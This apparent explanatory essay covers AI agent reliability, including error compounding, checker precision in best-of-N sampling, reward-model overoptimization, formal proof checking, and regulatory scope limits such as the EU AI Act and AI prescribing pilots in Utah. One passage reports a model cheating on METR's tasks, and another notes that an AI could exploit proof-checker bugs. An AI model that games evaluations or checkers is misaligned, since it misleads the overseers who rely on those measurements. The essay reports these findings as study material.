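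The actual pattern is less regular. In February 2026, METR estimated the same model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at only 63 minutes, whereas Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of about four hours and 40 minutes. This is probably because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. An agent may almost always fail an hour-long task because it lacks a particular skill, yet almost always complete a ten-hour task.

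In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, an agent would fail the thirty-minute tasks up to fifteen times as often as the two-minute ones. Beyond thirty minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer.

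Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues removed these differences in difficulty in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even small models almost always got the first turn right, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns.

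The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Using a larger model didn't remove this effect, but letting models reason before answering largely did. Among the reasoning models they tested, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one response, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. For models that don't reason first, the simple formula can be too optimistic because one mistake makes the next more likely.

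### Why an agent can survive its own mistakes

The simple formula is too pessimistic when an agent can find and repair its mistakes. Suppose it repairs a share r of them before they do any damage. The chance that a step ruins the task falls from e to e(1 − r), and the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^T

This table assumes that the agent gets one step in 100 wrong.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
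|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Correcting 90% of mistakes helps as much as making 90% fewer. Ord noticed that human success rates in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than they would if the chance of failure were the same in every minute of a task, and suggested that people may be better than AI models at correcting earlier errors.

Models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so an agent with a 1% chance per minute of making an error it doesn't repair would finish fewer than one such task in a hundred. To finish half of them, it would have to keep that chance to about 0.14% per minute. The same models make mistakes much more often than that, so they must be repairing most of their mistakes.

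Software makes such repairs unusually easy. A compiler rejects some kinds of faulty code, tests fail when a function returns the wrong value, and the agent can go back to an earlier version. The compiler and tests give the agent information that doesn't depend on its own judgment, much as the bank records did in Angela Lipps's case. Other work offers fewer such signals, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as emailing a customer the wrong price. An agent can also use a check to select the best of many attempts, but this has its own risks.

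The formula also requires somebody to decide what counts as a step, which could be a minute of human time, a command or a single word of output. If a task takes 100,000 words and any wrong word ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time must average only about seven wrong words per million. In practice, an agent can make more errors than this and still succeed, because most wrong words in a long piece of work do no lasting harm.

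### What the latest measurements show

Time horizons have become hard to measure because METR has too few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026, METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An automatic check isn't exact if a model can cheat it, and here the estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored the cheating.

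METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

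METR had seen a similar contrast in June in tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model completed some difficult software tasks that no public model had completed before, but on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize.

In results from real workplaces, AI models do worse than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare projections for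 one kind of task with records of another, so their exact size means little. But the gap is too large to ignore, and Naam attributes it to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

There are at least two reasons why models would do better when a computer can check the result. The model can use the check to find its mistakes while it works, and developers can use it to train the model through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts. This training works well for code and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. The current evidence doesn't separate the two effects.

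Neither reason depends on how many answers are possible, and one of METR's new tasks suggests that having few possible answers isn't enough to prevent errors. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task is closed in form, since the model reads an argument someone else wrote and gives it a score. But the model can't test the argument by running it, and it has no record of the right score to compare with.

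## What happens when an AI tries many candidates and a checker picks one?

A programmer can ask a language model to write the same function fifty times, run each version against a set of tests, and keep the first one that passes. Developers also use this method to solve mathematics problems and to collect examples for training new models. The checker may be a set of tests, a second language model that judges the answers, or a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score.

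Suppose a share p of the model's candidates is right, and the checker passes every right candidate and a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt has a chance p of producing a right answer that the checker accepts, and a chance (1 − p)f of producing a wrong one that it accepts. Otherwise the model tries again. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

precision = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

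| Share of candidates that are right (p) | Precision if f is 5% | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 100% |

This is Bayes' rule again, with p as the base rate. If only one candidate program in a thousand is right, a test that accepts one in 20 wrong programs will accept about 50 wrong programs for every right one.

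The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. After a rejection, the next candidate has the same chances as the last, so on a given problem an answer accepted at the hundredth attempt is as trustworthy as one accepted at the first. More attempts only make it likelier that the checker accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts as

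precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any one candidate. If p is 10% and f is 5%, the chance is 10% after one attempt, 55% after ten and 69% after fifty. It then stays at 69%, however long the model goes on.

When an AI generates fifty programs, the fiftieth comes from the same model as the first and is just as likely to work, so generating more programs doesn't lower the share expected to work. Adding strangers to a police face gallery does lower the share of records that are correct matches, because the gallery contains at most one person the police are looking for.

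Real checkers also reject some right answers, which matters most when there are few attempts. Iyengar tested this on 492 software problems, using a language model to judge an AI agent's repairs. With one attempt per problem, the agent fixed 32.5%. When the judge rejected every repair it scored below 0.5, the share fixed fell to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were correct and the agent had no second attempt.

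### Hard problems and late acceptances

When problems vary in difficulty, an answer accepted after many attempts is more likely to be wrong than one accepted early. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so the ones still running after fifty are mostly those it can hardly ever solve. On these, p is tiny, so nearly everything the checker accepts is wrong.

Suppose one candidate in two is right on half of the problems, one in a thousand is right on the other half, and f is 5% on all of them.

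| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 71% | 87% |
| 10 | 48% | 22% | 30% | 68% |
| 100 | 49% | 51% | 0.3% | 49% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the share of right answers by less than one point and the share of wrong answers by 29 points. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, allowing 100 attempts is slightly worse than not using the model.

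Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. HumanEval's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests then showed which accepted programs worked. One task was to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty program converted every number to a whole number first, and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

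Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the share of tasks that GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, solved on its first attempt, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

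In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed a solution, then had human experts recheck a sample of the passed solutions. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that checked the same kind of sample found only about a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts.

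Such errors can get into the next model, because developers train on accepted solutions. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on solutions picked from either two or sixteen attempts per problem. Sixteen attempts gave three times as many training examples, but the model trained on them averaged 20.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 21.7% for the model trained on solutions from two attempts. The difference is small, and they attribute it to lucky guesses, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

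The share f also depends on the model that writes the candidates. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are presumably nearly right and fail only in cases the tests leave out. Weaker models' accepted programs are still more often wrong because p, the share of candidates that are right, is also lower. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, its precision is 97%, while a weak model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 1.5% has a precision of 88%.

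A checker that worked well with last year's model may therefore pass many more of the new model's errors. Iyengar found the same shift in 16 of 19 reward models, where a fixed threshold let through more wrong answers from a larger model than from a smaller one. Resetting the threshold for each model removed the effect, but this fix can't be used with pass/fail tests of a program, which have no threshold.

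### The highest score

Many systems score every candidate and submit the one with the highest score instead of stopping at the first one the checker accepts. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose candidates' true quality and the scorer's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. The scorer then overrates the best-scoring of ten candidates by about 1.1 points on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by about 2.3. In this mild case, the winner's true quality also exceeds the average candidate's by the same amounts, so a longer search still finds better candidates.

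Trying more candidates stops helping when a few bad ones get extreme scores. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is worthless, but a flaw in the scorer ranks it above everything else. The chance of including at least one such candidate is about 1% among ten candidates and 63% among 1,000. The same formula gives the chance of a false match in a gallery of a million.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model to represent people's real preferences, then selected answers with a second reward model that only approximated it. Past some point, selecting harder for the approximate score lowered the gold score, both when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers and when they trained a model by reinforcement learning. *Test-time Verification via Optimal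 Transport* (2025) summarizes theoretical work with a similar finding, that the average quality of the highest-scoring answer may stop improving as candidates are added.

Picking the highest-scoring answer sometimes works better than having a language model accept or reject each one. Iyengar compared the two methods using answers from Llama-3.1-70B and a score that combines many imperfect checkers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer among 4 to 64 candidates was right 86–93% of the time, while language models that accepted or rejected each answer reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, and a single call to a judge did better, at 46–49%. With many candidates, the result depends on how accurate the scorer is on the answers it scores highest, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

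### More votes and more judges

If no checker is available, a system can collect many answers and submit the most common one. This works when the right answer is also the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer on 40%, and scattered answers on the rest. The most common answer among several hundred attempts will almost always be that wrong one, so this method does worse than a single attempt.

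*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) concludes that voting achieves almost all of its possible gains within a few dozen attempts, and that on problems like this one, further attempts lower accuracy. In Iyengar's figures, Llama-3-8B made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems and produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but voting picked the right answer to only about 43%.

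Adding judges has a similar limit, since judges tend to make the same mistakes. On the set of 500 mathematics problems, a judge drawn at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.84. A majority vote over nine such judgments accepted 95.5% of the right answers and 53.4% of the wrong ones, which lowered the multiplier to 1.79. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote did not catch them.

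On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less. With nine calls instead of one, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 candidates per question, nine calls made the final answer right 4.8 percentage points more often than one call did. Iyengar proves that, in general, when this method is used with many candidates, extra votes lower precision if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

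### Matching accounts in a growing pool

Some AI searches are more like a face search, with a fixed list of candidates and one right person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could match 987 professional profiles to the same people's discussion forum accounts, after removing names and other direct identifiers from the accounts. They held precision at 90% and measured *recall*, the share of people correctly matched, as the pool of accounts grew.

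| Accounts in the pool | Recall, similarity search alone | Recall, with a language model comparing the closest candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

Recall fell with the logarithm of the pool's size, as face recognition accuracy did in 2002. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowered recall by about 11 points for the similarity search and about seven for the fuller comparison. The larger pool led to more missed matches because the researchers required more confidence before accepting a match, to keep precision at 90%. Police likewise have to raise the threshold when they search a larger gallery.

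This was a closed-set search, meaning everyone had an account in the pool. Precision at the same confidence level would be lower if some people had no account there.

### When the check is exact

With an exact check, f is zero, as in the last column of the precision table, so everything the checker accepts is right, no matter how rare right candidates are or how many the system tries. Open-ended search can therefore be reliable, and the clearest examples come from mathematics.

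The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a map of three variables that breaks the rule:

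F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program confirms at once. The rest of the check needs only arithmetic. F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo F, because it would have to send that one point back to all three.

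The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why a blind search would almost certainly have failed. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The base rate of correct candidates is therefore close to zero, so a candidate accepted by any of the imperfect checkers described above would almost certainly have been wrong. But this check lets anyone be sure of the answer without knowing how the AI found it or how many failures came first.

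A long proof is harder to check than a counterexample, but a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, both with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent each combine the entries of a square table into one number, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a power of the table's size, but the proofs show that no power is enough for the permanent.

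People couldn't check some of these proofs unaided. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November has 17.4 million lines of Lean. A mathematician who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need more than 600 days to finish.

The record so far supports trusting checks by Lean, a formal proof checker. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed retracting, while several without one had been withdrawn.

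A search with an exact check can still come back empty, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that most fields have no such check.

### What a proof checker can't check

Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the definitions and the theorem say what a mathematician meant. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the counting numbers to stop at zero, which makes "2 − 3 = 0" provable. Someone who forgets this while translating a conjecture can produce a formal version that is much easier than the original, or true when the original is false.

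Definitions can go wrong in the same way. The theorem about the permanent concerns circuits built from additions, multiplications and constants. If a formal definition accidentally left out the constants, the circuits could compute less, and proving that they can't compute the permanent would be a weaker result.

A powerful search makes such slips more likely to matter. If the intended theorem is false but its formal version has a loophole, every proof that Lean accepts must use the loophole. A person therefore needs to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it is a closed task because the person only compares two statements of one theorem. Small differences between the Lean and ordinary versions don't by themselves make a result wrong, but Aaronson expects people who deny that AI can solve such problems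 to seize on them.

The checking program can have faults too. Past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson sees no sign that any recent AI proof relies on such a bug, but he thinks an AI system that tried to exploit the remaining weaknesses could almost certainly prove something false. Checking a result in a second, independently written program guards against this, because the two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did this with a system called Isabelle on the day of the announcement. Lean versions appeared the same day.

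### Bug reports with and without a crash

Software security uses both kinds of search on the same material. A language model can read a program's source code and list places where an attacker might break in. The list takes almost no effort to produce, and each entry can read like an expert's report.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received many such reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports looked like careless AI output. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, so the maintainers had to read about 20 to find one. The senders had generated candidates without checking them, which left the slowest and most laborious part of the work to a small group of mostly unpaid volunteers. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards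 for reports.

The missing check caused more of the trouble than the use of AI did. In the autumn of 2025, a security researcher sent curl a long list of suspected faults that he had found with AI tools and reviewed himself. The list led to dozens of fixes.

A computer can do most of the checking for some kinds of bug. If a program mishandles its memory, a particular input will often make it crash, especially when developers run it with a tool that stops it at the first illegal memory access. An AI system can generate thousands of inputs and report only those that cause a crash. The maintainers then run the reported inputs themselves and see each fault within seconds.

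DARPA, the US military's research agency, used this kind of check in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. To score for finding a vulnerability, a team's system had to submit an input that triggered it. The systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones.

A reproducible crash proves that the program fails on that input, but not that an attacker could supply it, because testers often run one piece of a program by itself and feed it data that the rest of the program would block. Some flaws, such as a login page that accepts an expired password, cause no crash, so a maintainer still has to read the report and work out whether it is true.

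## How do regulators and industries use narrow scope as a safety measure?

A proof checker can't verify that an acne cream suits a patient or that the lane ahead of a driverless car is open. When a task has no exact check, regulators often restrict the system in advance by limiting the inputs it accepts, the outputs it can give, the people it serves or the actions it may take.

### How EU law separates a face check from a face search

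The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses and labels others *high-risk*. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

The EU AI Act has very different rules for biometric verification and remote biometric identification. It defines biometric verification as a one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier, in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*. A *remote biometric identification system*, as defined on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, identifies people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database.

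| Use | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone, or checking a traveller against her own passport | Not high-risk |
| Searching recorded footage for a suspect | High-risk |
| Police searching live camera pictures in public places | Banned, with exceptions |
| Building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras | Banned |

Police may run a live search only where it is strictly necessary to look for missing people or particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must have passed a law allowing such searches, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one beforehand.

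For recorded footage, police will generally need approval within 48 hours of starting a search, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception seems to cover the detective with the still from the shop, even though nothing else yet points to the person his search returns. He still won't be allowed to make a decision with harmful legal effects based on the match alone.

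The Act's recitals give several reasons for treating the two tasks differently. According to Recital 17, verification is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights compared with systems that can process many people's data without their active involvement. Recital 54, in the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, adds that inaccurate remote identification can produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. According to Recital 32, live searches can make people feel constantly watched and leave little time to correct mistakes.

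These reasons don't include the growth of false matches with gallery size, and the Act sets no numerical limit on that size. The legal distinction therefore doesn't quite match the statistical one. A passenger who steps up to an airline's boarding camera takes an active part, so the search would probably not count as remote, even though the software compares her with everyone on the flight. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a broadcaster that searches its archive for the faces of public figures is running a remote system.

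The exceptions for live searches also force police to keep shorter watchlists. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU, lists many people only to check that they are obeying court conditions, a purpose the exceptions don't allow. If the force had used a random tenth of its 2024–25 watchlist, then by the growth formula, false alerts would have fallen from ten to about one, and correct alerts from 2,067 to about 207. Fewer innocent passers-by would have been stopped, but each alert would have been no more likely to be correct. Precision would have stayed at 99.5%, because both kinds of alert fall in proportion.

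For high-risk identification, the Act also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border agencies. If both reviewers see only the same two pictures, they may well make the same mistake, as the examiners did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

### The exemption for a "narrow procedural task"

The high-risk list covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and border control. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

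- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's marking, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing files

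A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that sorts job applications by the language they are written in may qualify, but software that ranks applicants by likely performance does not.

Recital 53 of the EU AI Act says that some tasks are so limited that using AI for them adds little risk, even in a sensitive area. One of its examples is detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. This task is narrow in the legal sense, but it involves comparing every application with every other. Ten thousand applications make about 50 million pairs, so software that wrongly links one pair in a million would report about 50 false duplicates. A clerk who opens both files will notice the mistake, but a system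 that automatically rejects the later application may shut out an honest applicant.

The company selling the system decides whether its own product is exempt, so it could describe a tool that shapes hiring decisions as merely preparatory. An honest company could also misread the rule, since "narrow" and "materially influencing" have no exact meaning. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission's guidelines on the classification were still drafts in July 2026, two years after the Act was adopted.

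The Act lets national authorities check a company's claim that its system is exempt. Before selling it, the company must write down why the system qualifies and register the system in an EU database. The company must also show its reasoning to the authorities on request. These *market surveillance authorities*, which enforce most of the Act, can reclassify a system and fine a company that misclassified it to escape the rules.

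That is a good reply for tools that rank people, because under the profiling rule they cannot be exempt, whatever the company calls them. It is weaker for a tool that summarizes applications. The company can truthfully describe the summary as preparation, yet an applicant may lose the job because the software left out her best qualification. Nobody would learn that from a register, so an authority would have to compare summaries with the original applications and check whether the differences changed any decisions.

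In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to the Act. PPC Land reports that Parliament and the member states put it back in their provisional agreement, and Digital Policy Alert lists a registration requirement in the version that took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For the listed uses, including remote biometric identification, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Parliament wanted the delay so that the standards and other support companies need would be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation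 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The ban on live police searches has applied since February 2025 and isn't affected. But the two-person check and the other duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody can compare the harm done by systems under those duties with the harm done by exempt ones.

### A test for one eye disease

Medical regulators have restricted products by purpose for much longer. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical device tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the device's *intended use*, meaning what it is for and which patients it suits. The FDA judges the evidence for that use, and the company may not market the device for other uses.

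Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect it without a doctor interpreting the images of the eye. The authorization covered adults 22 or older who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics had to use one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. They were not to use the system on patients who were pregnant, had symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or had already had certain eye treatments.

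The outputs were equally limited. The software could report that a patient had more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that she didn't and should be tested again in a year. It could also reject poor-quality images. A negative result did not rule out glaucoma or other eye diseases.

In the trial behind the decision, Michael Abràmoff, the system's inventor, and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists at a separate centre then diagnosed the same patients from more detailed images, without seeing the software's results. The researchers' preset targets were 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the software correctly identifies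 as disease-free.

The main analysis included 819 people. The software found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 89.5%. It would have sent 238 people to a specialist, and 173 of them needed to go, a precision of 73%.

Limiting the test to people with diabetes is a major reason that figure is high. The table gives the figure for other groups, calculated with Bayes' rule and assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

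| Share of patients who have the disease | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|
| 24% (the trial) | 73% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |

Narrow scope therefore works here partly by raising the base rate of the disease. That rate may be lower in an ordinary diabetes clinic than in the trial, because the researchers deliberately recruited more patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have the disease.

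Strict limits on inputs can leave some patients without a result. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a different retinopathy system in Thai clinics and reported in 2020 that it rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too poor to grade. Nurses were often working in badly lit rooms. Rejecting a bad picture is safer than guessing, but the patient may then have to travel to another clinic, and some won't go.

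In a small randomized trial at Johns Hopkins University, published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues divided 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, into two groups. All of those offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. The participants were too young for the software's original authorization. The trial is good evidence that an immediate test reaches more patients, but it didn't compare the software's accuracy inside and outside its permitted scope.

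### Utah's acne prescriptions

Since October 2026, an AI system made by Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah, a broader task than only referring patients to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, the patient answers questions about her medical history and scans her face with her phone from five angles. The system can only choose from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It offers creams and other treatments applied to the skin, but no pills. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without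 a doctor*.

The list of treatments limits the damage a wrong choice can do. A programmer can enforce it completely, because software that can select only from a list of creams can't prescribe an opioid, whatever the patient types. The limit on which patients the pilot accepts is harder to enforce, because the system has to notice when a patient has a different skin disease and refer her. Every acne treatment on the list is wrong for her, just as every photo in the police gallery is a wrong match for a man who isn't in it.

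Doctors' oversight loosens in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

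ASCO AI in Oncology describes the later reviews as more frequent, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state.

These tests can detect common problems but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be up to about 0.6%. A low rate is plausible because acne creams seldom cause serious harm, but that reassurance comes more from the choice of drugs than from the number of patients.

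Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. In the first stage, physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, which could make them more likely to agree with it, as in the experiments with face matches. It would be a better test if some physicians wrote their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

Utah had already tried a different combination of limits with an AI system from Doctronic. The system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It covers more diseases than Nolla's system but makes a smaller decision, because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

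Those limits didn't satisfy the state's medical licensing board. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot, objecting that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so officials were relying on oversight as well as narrow scope to defend the pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy says reviewers have rated the reported incidents from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

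The required level of agreement also varies. In another Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Legion handles renewals and must refer patients with signs of suicidal thoughts or mania to a clinician. The system must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's target of 95% may be reasonable for acne, since two competent doctors could prefer different creams, but it would allow 25 disagreements among 500 patients.

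Two state bodies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, enforce Nolla's limits through a contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption from state licensing law to twelve months and to the services in the company's proposal. Changing the proposal requires the written consent of all parties, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

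The contract says explicitly that it isn't an endorsement by the state, and it can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. If it is, Utah's permission alone is not enough.

### Where a driverless car may drive

A driverless car encounters far more varied situations than an acne app, so its makers restrict where and when it drives. An automated driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed for. It can specify streets, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Within this domain, the car must do all the driving and come to a safe stop if something fails. A company applying to run driverless cars in California states the domain, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can narrow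 it by changing the company's permit.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, extends its service in steps, starting with trials on closed courses and then testing on public roads. It added freeways late, and by November 2026 it allowed its cars on them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

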